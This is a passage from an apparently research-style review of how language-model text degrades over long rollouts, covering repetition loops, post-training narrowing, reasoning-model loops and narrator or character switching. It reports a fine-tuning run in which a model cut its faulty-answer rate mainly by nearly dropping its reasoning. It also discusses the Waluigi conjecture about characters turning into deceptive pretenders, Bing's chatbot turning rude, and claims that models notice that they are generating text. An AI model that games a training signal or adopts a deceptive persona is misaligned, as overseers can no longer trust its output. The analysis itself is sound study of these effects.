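Ivgi and colleagues measured repetition in generated biographies by dividing the number of distinct tokens by the total number of tokens, so lower scores mean more repetition. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8. All the models' scores fell much faster with length than those of human text. The weaker models scored below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while the stronger models' scores declined more slowly.

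Larger models also do better on other measures. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) found that larger GPT-2 models produced text closer to human text on MAUVE, although human judges rated the small model above the medium one. MAUVE scores fell steadily as the texts got longer. *LongWeave* found that quality tended to rise with model size on its long writing tasks.

Model family can matter more than size, at least in one narrow test. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, ran greedy decoding from 96 random pairs of tokens, with only the last two tokens as context. In Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, between 37% and 80% of the starts ended with one token repeating forever. In GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of text, at most 5% did. But the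 effect vanished in four of six models when the context was 16 tokens.

### Fewer loops doesn't mean stable entropy

The results on loops and on entropy are compatible because they mostly come from different decoding rules. Ivgi and colleagues mainly used greedy decoding, where a better model has many loops to avoid. Cao and colleagues used pure sampling, where even GPT-2 Large hardly ever looped.

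Loops also lower the average entropy. Suppose 5% of a small model's rollouts are loops with an entropy near zero and the rest have an entropy of 3.0, for an average of about 2.85. A larger model that wrote no loops but was otherwise identical would average 3.0. If human text averages 2.5, the larger model has a bigger calibration error even though its text is better.

A model that loops less may also be failing in a less visible way. Ivgi and colleagues gave models lists to complete about people who don't exist. The share of invented answers was about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones. The larger models repeated themselves less, so a count of repeated phrases would show an improvement. It isn't obvious how to score these answers for simulation fidelity, because hardly any human documents list 25 comics by an invented artist.

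### Larger models and longer texts

Cao and colleagues' largest model has 72 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much stronger than any they tested. Companies generally don't release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement on them. The newer families had better exponents than the older ones, and that trend may have continued. The improvement may also have come from the choice of training data, in which case extrapolating from size alone could overestimate or underestimate how long larger models stay coherent.

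The limit of 1,024 tokens is the bigger gap, since that is only about two pages. The derailment model doesn't include recovery, so it predicts that nearly every rollout is ruined if it runs long enough. But He and colleagues found that small models partly recovered from a shuffled context within a few dozen words. If large base models also recover, their entropy would level off somewhere after the first thousand tokens, and a long rollout might be no worse than a medium one. If they don't, Greenblatt's forecast that long rollouts will stay easy to tell from human text looks right for prose.

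The 16,000-token stories that Roush and colleagues collected don't establish whether larger base models stay coherent for longer. The stories came from instruction-tuned models, and the reported decline is an average over models of very different sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the larger ones stayed coherent for longer.

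## What does post-training change?

Tuned models usually stay coherent over a few pages, while base models of the same size often do not. This is largely because a tuned model's next-token probabilities are more concentrated, so sampling picks a bad token less often.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per step, in effect the model's perplexity on its own text. A text would have a branching factor of about 1.2 if one token in four were an even choice between two words and the rest were certain.

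Researchers compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories and other tasks, with 50 samples per prompt. Post-training cut the branching factor by two to five times overall, and sometimes reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those starting values held for 20 tokens, the base model would in effect be choosing among 4 × 10²¹ openings and the tuned model among 38. The decoding rule also matters less for tuned models, because there is little left to truncate.

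The branching factor usually fell as the text got longer, in base models too. Braverman's and Cao's teams measured rising entropy, but they used pure sampling, while Yang and colleagues used top-p at 0.9 and computed entropy after truncation. Basu and colleagues had already found that tight truncation makes GPT-2's text more predictable as it goes on. Loops also lower the branching factor, so a fall isn't always a good sign.

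Base models can also produce this narrow kind of text. When Yang and colleagues started a base model off with a few words in the style of a tuned one, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gave base models example answers and hints about content, and their answers were then as similar to a tuned model's answers as the tuned model's answers were to one another. An assistant is one of the characters that a base model can simulate, and post-training makes it the default.

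*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that base and tuned models agree on the most probable token at most positions, and differ mainly in early tokens and in stylistic ones such as transitions and disclaimers. But models that agree on the top token can still write very differently when sampled. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model 0.95, greedy decoding picks it from both. Under pure sampling at those probabilities, the tuned model would choose the top token 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, and the base model about once in 90 million attempts.

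### Human text or a single register?

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that tuned models predicted human text worse than their base models did, which suggests that post-training doesn't restore the simulation of human text. The paper compared the base versions of Llama 2 and the fully open OLMo with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. The tuned versions had higher perplexity on web pages, encyclopedia articles and news, and even on chat data of the kind used to tune them. Giving both versions more next-token training on the same texts didn't close the gap.

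On text that they had generated, the tuned models gave their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. But on human text, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

The tuned model's answers also resembled one another. The team collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, sampling the base model at top-p 0.7 and the tuned one at 0.9, which gave the two sets of answers similar variety in short word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers on average, nearly twice the base model's share. About a quarter of the tuned answers had a 25-token sequence in common. These shared passages, which the team calls anchor spans, appeared in the same order across answers, with freer text in between.

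Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that anchor spans work like an outline, so a model that can predict where its text is going can write towards that point and is less likely to drift off topic. They argue that any model that acts towards a goal needs to be able to predict its own output in this way, while a model of human documents has to preserve the uncertainty in them. The answers clearly overlap, but that doesn't prove that the anchor spans keep the text coherent.

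Some of the variety lost across answers reappears within each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned models give longer answers that combine information from several base-model answers. The longer answers may be more useful to someone asking a question, but human documents don't vary this way. Columnists, for example, usually write different columns instead of each surveying everyone's opinions.

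Post-training therefore replaces the base model's simulation of human writers more than it restores it. A tuned model may come closer than a base model to the share of human-written pages that make sense, but match the variation between authors much worse. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises log loss, which fits this account. The new style isn't perfectly stable either, since chat models can drift from their assistant persona in long conversations.

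### Tuned models without a chat template

A tuned model's input is normally in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's text and the assistant's. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that much of the narrowing depends on this template. They asked each of 14 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most answers given with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those given without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

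In the main experiment, 16 tuned models received no template, only a short neutral opening such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from a set of 36 openings, for a total of 256,000. The texts covered well over a hundred subjects, but the most common subjects differed by model family. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, while Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1%. Tuned models evidently keep some ability to write many kinds of document, but the study doesn't show how much because it included no base models or human text for comparison.

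Loops also came back in some of the texts. Kwon and Zou called a text degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of all the texts were degenerate, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. The comparison between families is rough because the DeepSeek group consisted of two models with 671 billion parameters each, while the seven Qwen models included one with 7 billion.

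More than 96% of the loops ran to the length limit, as expected with Kwon and Zou's top-p setting of 0.9, which easily locks models into loops. Many loops repeated polite assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to", which appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. Base models would presumably repeat these phrases far less often.

### Loops in reasoning models

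Reasoning models are tuned models that write out long working before they answer. They have made looping a common problem again, even with an ordinary prompt and template. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. A looser rule of ten tokens and ten repeats mostly caught harmless reuse of formulas.

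The table gives results for greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for the distilled Qwen and Llama models, and QwQ-32B was the teacher for the OpenThinker3 models.

| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
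| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |

Greedy decoding gives almost the same answer every time, so the effective sample size is closer to 60, the number of problems, than to 1,200, the number of answers. The differences are still large. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote longer answers than the larger ones.

Within each family, larger models looped less, and models trained on a teacher's answers looped far more than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B's answers, and would loop about as rarely as QwQ-32B if it had learned them perfectly. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The same argument applies to base models, which learn from human text, but here the teacher can be run for comparison.

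The researchers compared the student and teacher directly on one problem, which asks for the probability that the last of six alphabetised letter pairs contains G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, ended up repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text off where the final loop began and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations reached a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50.

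On another problem, however, the student made the same mistake several times before settling into a final loop. When the teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at that point, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. A long enough stretch of bad text can therefore make a model loop even if it would probably not have written that text itself.

Hard problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often solved a problem and then kept repeating that they were about to give the answer, which happened more on easy problems because they solved more of them.

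### A puzzle that produces loops

To isolate the causes, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial puzzle. A start point leads to a junction with five separate paths out, one of which leads to the goal. The model gets a shuffled list of all the connections and writes a route one point at a time. In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3, much as written reasoning sometimes backtracks.

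Only the junction is difficult, because every other point has a single way forward. Suppose that the model can't work out which of the five exits is right. Next-token training then gives the lowest loss if the model divides the 0.7 equally:

P(each exit) = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

P(jump back to the start) = 0.3

Greedy decoding therefore jumps back to the start, returns to the junction, and jumps back again. In the training data the right exit was more than twice as likely as the jump, but the model is unsure which exit is right, so it splits that probability among the exits and the jump becomes the most probable single move. Three exits would be enough, since 0.7 / 3 is also below 0.3. Pipis and colleagues call the effect risk aversion. In a proof, the right exit might be the next useful step and the jump a restatement of something already known.

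A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as this calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from picking an exit at random. Looping almost vanished when the paths were shorter, which made the right exit easier to learn.

The second cause, correlated errors, can operate even when the probabilities are nearly right. In another version of the puzzle, each training route takes a random exit, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it was wrong. Each exit should have a probability of 0.2, but a trained model might give one exit 0.25 and another 0.15. It tends to favour the same exit at the next visit, so greedy decoding tries the same wrong path over and over. In 4,000 test puzzles, the model visited its most-used exit 11.8 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles.

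Greedy decoding causes much of this, although Pipis and colleagues count it as an error in learning. The training routes choose exits without regard to which have already failed, so even a perfect model would give all five the same probability on every visit, and it would loop forever if the program always broke ties the same way. Changing the data worked better. When the training routes slightly favoured untried exits, the model solved every puzzle under greedy decoding and never repeated an exit.

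Sampling at temperature 1 almost fully corrects for correlated errors. The model's routes averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner. Sampling only partly corrects for risk aversion. In a version whose training routes sometimes explored wrong exits, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model solved 72% of the puzzles within a length limit that allowed a perfect learner to solve nearly all of them. Sampling gets the model out of the loop, but the model still gives the right exit too little probability.

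The puzzle also shows how self-reinforcement can come from accurate prediction. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training route in 1,000 with a route that goes back and forth between the start and the junction indefinitely. An ordinary route makes that round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so after five round trips in a row, the chance that the text is one of the looping routes is about 71%. After eight, it is over 99%. With these routes added to the training data, the average number of jumps back from the junction at temperature 0.2 rose from 6.2 to 33.5.

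### Circular reasoning

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of reasoning problems. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 prompts designed to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. It separates numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table shows results for a few of the models tested. The open models all used the same moderate sampling settings.

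| Model | Kind | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

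Numerical loops were common in every kind of open model, probably because long decimals already contain so much repetition. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, which learn from examples of restating, doubting and retrying. This training gives them many easy ways to return to what they have already said.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues. Most of the conflict disappears when statement loops and numerical loops are counted separately. In the Qwen3 reasoning models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3%, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also fell with size in the distilled Qwen models, though only from 44.9% at 7 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion.

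The prompts were chosen to cause loops, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models loop in everyday use. With the same settings, no model looped on more than 3 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME. Higher temperatures reduced loops on LoopBench too, but numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1.

Before a statement loop began, the text usually returned to the same ideas in different words, and more sentences opened with "But" or "Wait". For eight reasoning models, the team trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state to detect this change. It flagged 64% to 76% of the loops in advance, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, so a program that stopped at every warning would cut off many good answers.

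### Repairing repetition in Qwen3.8

Recent models still sometimes repeat themselves. In November 2026, Zhang, Tong and colleagues reported in *One Byte, One Token* that Qwen3.8-27B did so in 2 of 10 samples on a long Chinese task and in none of 3 samples in another run. With so few samples, the first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and a model that loops 20% of the time would produce three clean samples in a row about half the time.

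The team's main project was to convert the model to read and write single bytes instead of tokens. Chinese characters usually take three bytes, so the converted model makes more sampling decisions for the same text, and each is another chance to enter a loop. Fine-tuning the converted model on 200 long contexts without repetition cut its repetition rate on the long Chinese task from 20% to 0%. The team recommends at least ten samples for such a test. If it used ten here, a model that still looped 20% of the time would have had an 11% chance of showing no loops. In another test, repetition on English inputs fell from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10 after fine-tuning on 513 long Chinese examples, a difference too small to show that the fine-tuning had an effect.

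Zhang and colleagues had larger samples when they trained the converted model to prefer its clean answers over its faulty ones. In the first attempt, the share of faulty answers (repetitive ones and ones that ran to the length limit) fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. When the model was first trained on its own short, correct answers, accuracy fell only to 92.7%. Another round cut the faulty share to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of 252 answers with written reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. The training had favoured the shortest clean answer to each prompt, and those answers often left out the reasoning.

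## How do characters and narrators drift or switch in a long rollout?

A base model lacks the default assistant character that post-training gives a model, so it has to infer who is writing from the text so far. A short opening rarely identifies the writer. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of a document that begins "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". After a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, assigned about a 90% probability to the text being from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. But the opening doesn't show which *Onion* writer wrote it, or when. Greenblatt argues that a base model averages over everyone who might have written the text so far, giving more weight to the likelier authors, rather than simulating one particular author.

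### Two possible authors

Suppose that only two people, Ann and Ben, could have written the opening about Bridget and the ferry, and that they are equally likely (all the numbers here are invented). Ann writes about Bridget's feelings in 80% of her sentences and about the ferry timetable in the other 20%. Ben writes about feelings in 40% of his and about the timetable in 60%. The model gives a sentence about feelings a probability of

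0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

and a sentence about the timetable a probability of 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that Ann is the author after each kind of sentence:

P(Ann | feelings) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.67

P(Ann | timetable) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.25

When the model writes the sentence itself, it writes about feelings 60% of the time and the timetable 40% of the time. The average probability of Ann is therefore 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as before. This holds for any numbers. If w stands for whatever comes next, then

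sum over w of P(w) × P(Ann | w) = sum over w of P(Ann) × P(w | Ann) = P(Ann)

because Ann's probabilities for the next piece of text add up to one. A perfect model that samples its own text has no overall tendency to move towards either author.

Individual rollouts do shift toward one author. In 20 sentences, Ann would typically write 16 about feelings and 4 about the timetable. Each sentence about feelings doubles the odds in her favour, and each one about the timetable divides them by three, so the odds reach about 800 to 1. Twenty typical sentences from Ben give odds of about 2,000 to 1 for him. Half of the rollouts settle on Ann and half on Ben, as if the program had tossed a coin at the start to choose who would write the whole story. This is faithful simulation, since most human stories have one author throughout.

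The result requires pure sampling. Greedy decoding would always choose a sentence about feelings, each of which doubles the odds that the author is Ann. Every rollout would settle on Ann, and none would mention the timetable, although Ann mentions it in one sentence out of five. Low temperatures and truncation also tend to favour whichever author is already more likely.

### How much switching is too much

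Suppose a perfect model assigns 99% probability to Ann and 1% to Ben. The chance that Ann's probability will ever fall to 50% is at most 2%, however long the text. This is because Ben's probability, averaged over all rollouts, must stay at 1%, and if 2% of rollouts reached 50% for Ben, they would account for that entire average.

A perfect model's probabilities also can't keep swinging back and forth. If P(Ann) starts at 50%, the squares of its step-by-step changes add up to at most 0.25 on average over a rollout of any length, because that average equals the variance of the final probability. A jump from 99% to 1% adds 0.96, so such jumps can happen at most about once every four rollouts on average. A model that exceeds these limits is making errors.

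Some human documents change narrator, and a faithful model has to match their rate. Suppose a change follows 1 sentence in 1,000 in human documents, but the model assigns it a probability of 1 in 100. Over 100 sentences, about 10% of the human texts and 63% of the rollouts would change narrator. This error raises the model's log loss on human text by at most 0.007 per sentence, or about 0.0003 per token for sentences of 20 tokens. That is a thirtieth of the increase from Greenblatt's stray token, so next-token training puts very little pressure on the model to correct the error.

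### What causes a switch

Some switches are learned from the training documents, such as when a blog story gives way to a comment section. Others probably come from documents with parts missing. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, describes a prompt that gives only the title of a blog post and asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model answered as if the whole post were there. Barnes suggests that this happens partly because the text of some training pages was in an image or was lost during data processing. A model that learned from such pages might also skip over a gap in its own text and carry on from somewhere else, which would match the training data but not human writing.

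In a dialogue, the speaker changes every few lines, and the model has to attribute each turn to the right character. If it attached the wrong name to 1% of turns, about 39% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one mix-up. After a mix-up, one character may go on to express another's opinions.

Dialogues can also turn into other kinds of document. Chakrabarti's *Situational awareness example* (2023), the notes for a training exercise, records several continuations of a conversation between Trurl and Klapaucius, two inventors from Stanisław Lem's stories. In one, code-davinci-002 started adding headings in capitals, as if the conversation were a game with rounds, and ended in invented physics jargon.

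A third cause is the limited context window. Once the text is longer than the window, the sentences that established Ann as the author drop out of it. Suppose the window holds five sentences and the model starts from even odds between Ann and Ben each time. At any given moment, there is a 6% chance that three or more of Ann's last five sentences are about the timetable. The model would then give Ben a probability of at least 87% and would probably continue as Ben. With a window of 50 sentences, the chance that Ann's text makes Ben the more likely author is only about 1 in 1,000.

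Unlikely words can also cause switches. Suppose the text so far makes it 99% likely that Ann is the author, and the program then samples a word that Ann uses once in 100,000 words and Ben once in 100. The odds go from 99 to 1 for Ann to about 10 to 1 for Ben. If the model's probabilities are right, this word comes up about once in 9,000 steps, and Ben is usually the right inference. But real models often give unlikely words too much probability. If this model gives the word a probability of 1 in 1,000, the switch happens about nine times too often. The model can't tell a sampling accident from a real clue about the author, because the context is the same in both cases.

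Copying then helps the change last. A misspelled name or a slip into the first person becomes part of the context, where induction heads can copy it, and each copy makes the next more likely. This works against the self-recovery that He and colleagues saw in small models.

### When the text looks machine-written

Another possible author is a language model. Barnes expects rollouts from current and near-future models to stop resembling the training documents fairly quickly as errors build up. Barnes argues that models, especially future ones, will probably be able to detect that the text came from a language model. They might then behave strangely, for instance by imitating earlier models whose output is in their training data.

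The two-author calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that 1 training document in 1,000 is machine-written, and that machine-written documents are 100 times as likely as human ones to repeat a sentence immediately. After two such repeats, the odds are 10 to 1 that a machine wrote the text. This is correct for the training data. But if the model then writes as a machine would, it produces more repeats, which strengthen the evidence for a machine author.

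Astral Codex Ten reports anecdotally that GPT-3 sometimes got stuck in a loop and then ended by describing the text as an example of a language model's output, presumably because its training data included GPT-2 samples.

Characters in a story sometimes remark that their world doesn't make sense. The same 2022 post seems to be the first report of this, and it attributes the observation to janus. It happens most often after the model makes a mistake, such as giving a character in a Victorian story a cell phone. A human author who wrote that would probably be telling a story about a dream or a simulation, so this one detail makes it plausible for the story to change genre and for the characters to wonder whether they are in one.

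The post's Harry Potter story, in which a professor explains magic books that create possible worlds, is weak evidence of how often this happens. To write it, janus used Loom, a program that shows several continuations and lets a person pick one at each branch. The blog's author then quoted the best parts. A person picking branches can also remove unwanted switches, so a long, coherent story made this way is weak evidence of how unguided rollouts behave.

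Chakrabarti's notes describe the same behaviour in code-davinci-002. Characters commented on oddities that had accumulated in the text and sometimes asked whether they were in a simulation. Mentioning *The Matrix* was an easy way to produce this deliberately, but getting the characters to act on what they had realised was harder because they usually dropped the subject. Chakrabarti calls these observations weak hunches and suggests the ordinary explanation that people have written a great deal about simulated worlds.

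*How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the stronger claim that larger models often become aware that they are generating text. One reader doubted that a model would write this without steering. Another reported the same experience with a larger model but wasn't allowed to share its outputs. Without published samples, nobody else can check the claim or compare how often this happens in model text and in human fiction.

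### Do good characters turn into their opposites?

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that long rollouts favour characters who are pretending over characters who are sincere. Suppose a prompt shows a chatbot called Bob agreeing that croissants are terrible. Bob might sincerely hate them. But rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so Bob might also secretly love croissants and be the hero of a story about a breakfast dictatorship. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and the pretender a waluigi, after Luigi's villainous rival in Nintendo's games.

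One line in praise of croissants permanently rules out the luigi, who sincerely hates them. The waluigi only pretends to hate them, so it can say anything the luigi would, and no line rules it out. Because every step has some chance of producing a revealing line, Nardo conjectured that the character will turn into a waluigi if the conversation goes on long enough.

This can't be true of a perfect model. If it starts at 50% for the waluigi, the average has to stay at 50%, so at most half of the rollouts can end up there. A commenter on the essay gave a simple example. The luigi always writes A, while the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability. Every A doubles the odds on the luigi:

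| As in a row so far | Probability of a waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

There is always some chance of a B, but it shrinks so quickly that the chance of ever seeing one is only 50%. Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided, since the probability of a waluigi can jump to 100% in a single token but falls only gradually. On average, though, the many gradual falls exactly balance the few jumps.

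Other commenters defended the conjecture by pointing to the context window. If the window holds ten letters, the model conditions on at most ten As, so the probability of a waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, and the chance of a B at each step is at least 1 in 2,050. If a waluigi that has written one B then writes only B, about 99% of rollouts collapse within 10,000 steps.

That calculation assumes that the model treats every window as the start of a new document. A model trained on windows cut from the middle of documents would learn that a window of ten As is less likely to come from a waluigi, since nearly every waluigi would already have written a B by the middle. If the documents are 1,000 letters long, only about 2 in a million windows of ten As come from a waluigi. The collapse would still happen eventually, but it would be extremely rare in texts of ordinary length. How a real model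 behaves depends on how its developers cut up long documents and on what it learned from them.

Nardo conceded in the discussion that the switch isn't inevitable. On this revised view, a limited context window favours characters that a short passage can establish, but a rollout can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word.

The essay's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes turned rude and, in the examples Nardo cites, never became polite again. Those examples came from a list of conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, which is unlikely to include conversations where it became polite again.

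Some reversals in a character also match patterns in human writing. If 30% of human stories that insist on a character's loyalty end in betrayal, then 30% of rollouts from the same openings should too.

### Continuing Conrad's *Typhoon*

There is little controlled evidence on how true base models change characters or narrators. Most of the reports above come from sessions that people guided by hand, and the entropy measurements on unguided rollouts don't record who is narrating. The most detailed experiment on a long story used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters.

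*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a model endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella about Captain MacWhirr, who steers a steamer through a hurricane. The model started from the novella's opening paragraph and wrote passages of up to 150 tokens, at temperature 0.8 with a repetition penalty of 1.2. Its context contained the latest passages (10 to 100 in the experiments) and a standing instruction that named the cast and required third-person prose set at sea. The main runs had 529 passages, or up to 79,000 tokens.

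Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judged each passage on its own and flagged 50% of those from ordinary runs as degenerate. The flagged passages fell into three groups:

- Narrative drift: two strangers called Kael and Lyra watch twin moons set, or the chief mate trudges through deep snow.
- Incoherence: a sentence about a storm turns into the word "sailors" over and over.
- Assistant talk: the narrator apologises for mistakes in earlier responses, or gives the number of a crisis hotline.

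Drift was common in all the runs. Assistant talk appeared almost only when the researchers also steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal state to make the prose calmer or stormier. Steering raised the flagged share to 58% or 65%, depending on the method.

To test whether bad text leads to more bad text, the researchers took stretches of ten consecutive passages from the runs and had the model write the next one. They used 200 stretches for each number of flagged passages from zero to ten. The judge rated 82% of continuations clean after ten clean passages, compared with 28% after ten flagged ones.

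This large difference combines two effects. If the story has already moved to Kael and Lyra, a good continuation stays with them, and the judge flags that too. For drift, a low score can therefore mean that the model is following its context accurately. The researchers also didn't assign bad contexts at random. A stretch with ten flagged passages comes from a part of a run that had already gone wrong, perhaps for reasons that were still present.

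The 50% figure also lacks a human baseline. The judge's instructions count settings incompatible with the voyage as drift, but Conrad's own last chapter includes scenes with the officers' wives at home. A detector the team trained to tell degenerate passages from the model's clean ones classified 70% of Conrad's paragraphs as degenerate, which suggests that even the model's clean prose was quite unlike his. The researchers fixed this by adding Conrad's text to the clean examples.

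The repetition penalty may have caused some of the drift, because it also applied to the tokens that make up "MacWhirr" and "Jukes". That could encourage misspelled names and new characters, and both occurred.

The standing instruction had a large effect on characters and point of view. The researchers tested shorter versions of it on steered runs, with ten runs per version. With the full instruction, 96% of the mentions of named characters were of Conrad's cast. With only a short description of the novella, this fell to 28%, and all of those mentions were of MacWhirr, whom the opening paragraph introduces. The most common name from outside the cast was Marlow, the narrator of Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, who appeared in about a tenth of the passages. The model may have inferred the right author but drifted into a different book. A version that named the cast but didn't specify a point of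 view produced first-person narration in 42% of passages, compared with 11% under the full instruction. The instruction stays in the context throughout, whereas Conrad's opening paragraph drops out of a ten-passage window after about 1,500 tokens.

The longest runs had 8,464 passages (up to 1.3 million tokens) and a window of 100 passages. In these runs, 79% to 92% of passages were degenerate. Using a detector to reject bad candidates before choosing each passage reduced this to 19% to 50%. In the ten-passage test, rejecting and retrying raised the share of clean continuations by about 15 percentage points after contexts with at least two flagged passages. It helped most after assistant talk (19 points) and least after incoherence (5 points). Steering the retries away from degenerate text didn't improve on plain retries.

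### Giving a base model a life story

Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the natural way to establish a narrator is to provide more text by that narrator. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation about using models to stand in for survey respondents, does this with backstories. The base model answers an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" with a first-person life story. The researchers put that story at the start of the context and then ask survey questions, which the model answers as the person in the story.

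Kang describes a base model as a mixture of voices whose prediction is an average over possible authors, as in the example of Ann and Ben. A label such as "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" fits a huge number of authors. A life story fits far fewer, because every sentence adds evidence about the person's circumstances, values and way of writing.

To represent a real population, the method matches each human respondent with a backstory. Each match is scored by multiplying the probabilities that the simulated person has each of the respondent's traits. If these are 0.9 for gender, 0.5 for age group and 0.8 for education, the score is 0.36. The researchers then choose matches with high scores. Compared with earlier ways of prompting a persona, this method gave answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys that were closer to the human distribution and more consistent with one another.

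Longer backstories worked better. Base models answered a series of interview questions, and a tuned model rejected answers that didn't fit with the rest. With these interviews as context, the models reproduced some partisan misperceptions, including people's tendency to overestimate how much the other party dislikes them.

Most of these tests required only a short answer after a long backstory. They show that a backstory can establish a persona, but it might still drift over thousands of tokens of the model's own text, especially once the backstory leaves the context window.

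Kang also proposes Tandem Models, in which a base model writes several replies and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. This might catch a change of speaker before it enters the context, much as rejecting candidates kept the *Typhoon* story cleaner. But selection also affects which author the text settles on. If the tuned model prefers Ann's sentences even slightly, the average probability that Ann is the author rises with each choice, and far more than half of the stories end up hers.

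## How stable are assigned characters and agents over long contexts?

Most controlled tests of character stability over long contexts use tuned models. A researcher writes a role into the system prompt, the instructions placed at the start of a conversation, and measures how well the model keeps to that role.

Such a test differs from a base model's rollout because a tuned model can fall back on a default character, the assistant, and because a conversation includes text the model didn't write. A perfect model that reads only its own samples has no average tendency to move towards any one author, but the proof of this fails once a user or another program supplies part of the text. For example, a user who asks only for recipes can push every conversation in the same direction. Drift in a dialogue may therefore come partly from the other side's words, and that part tells us little about a base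 model writing alone.

### Losing an instruction within eight rounds

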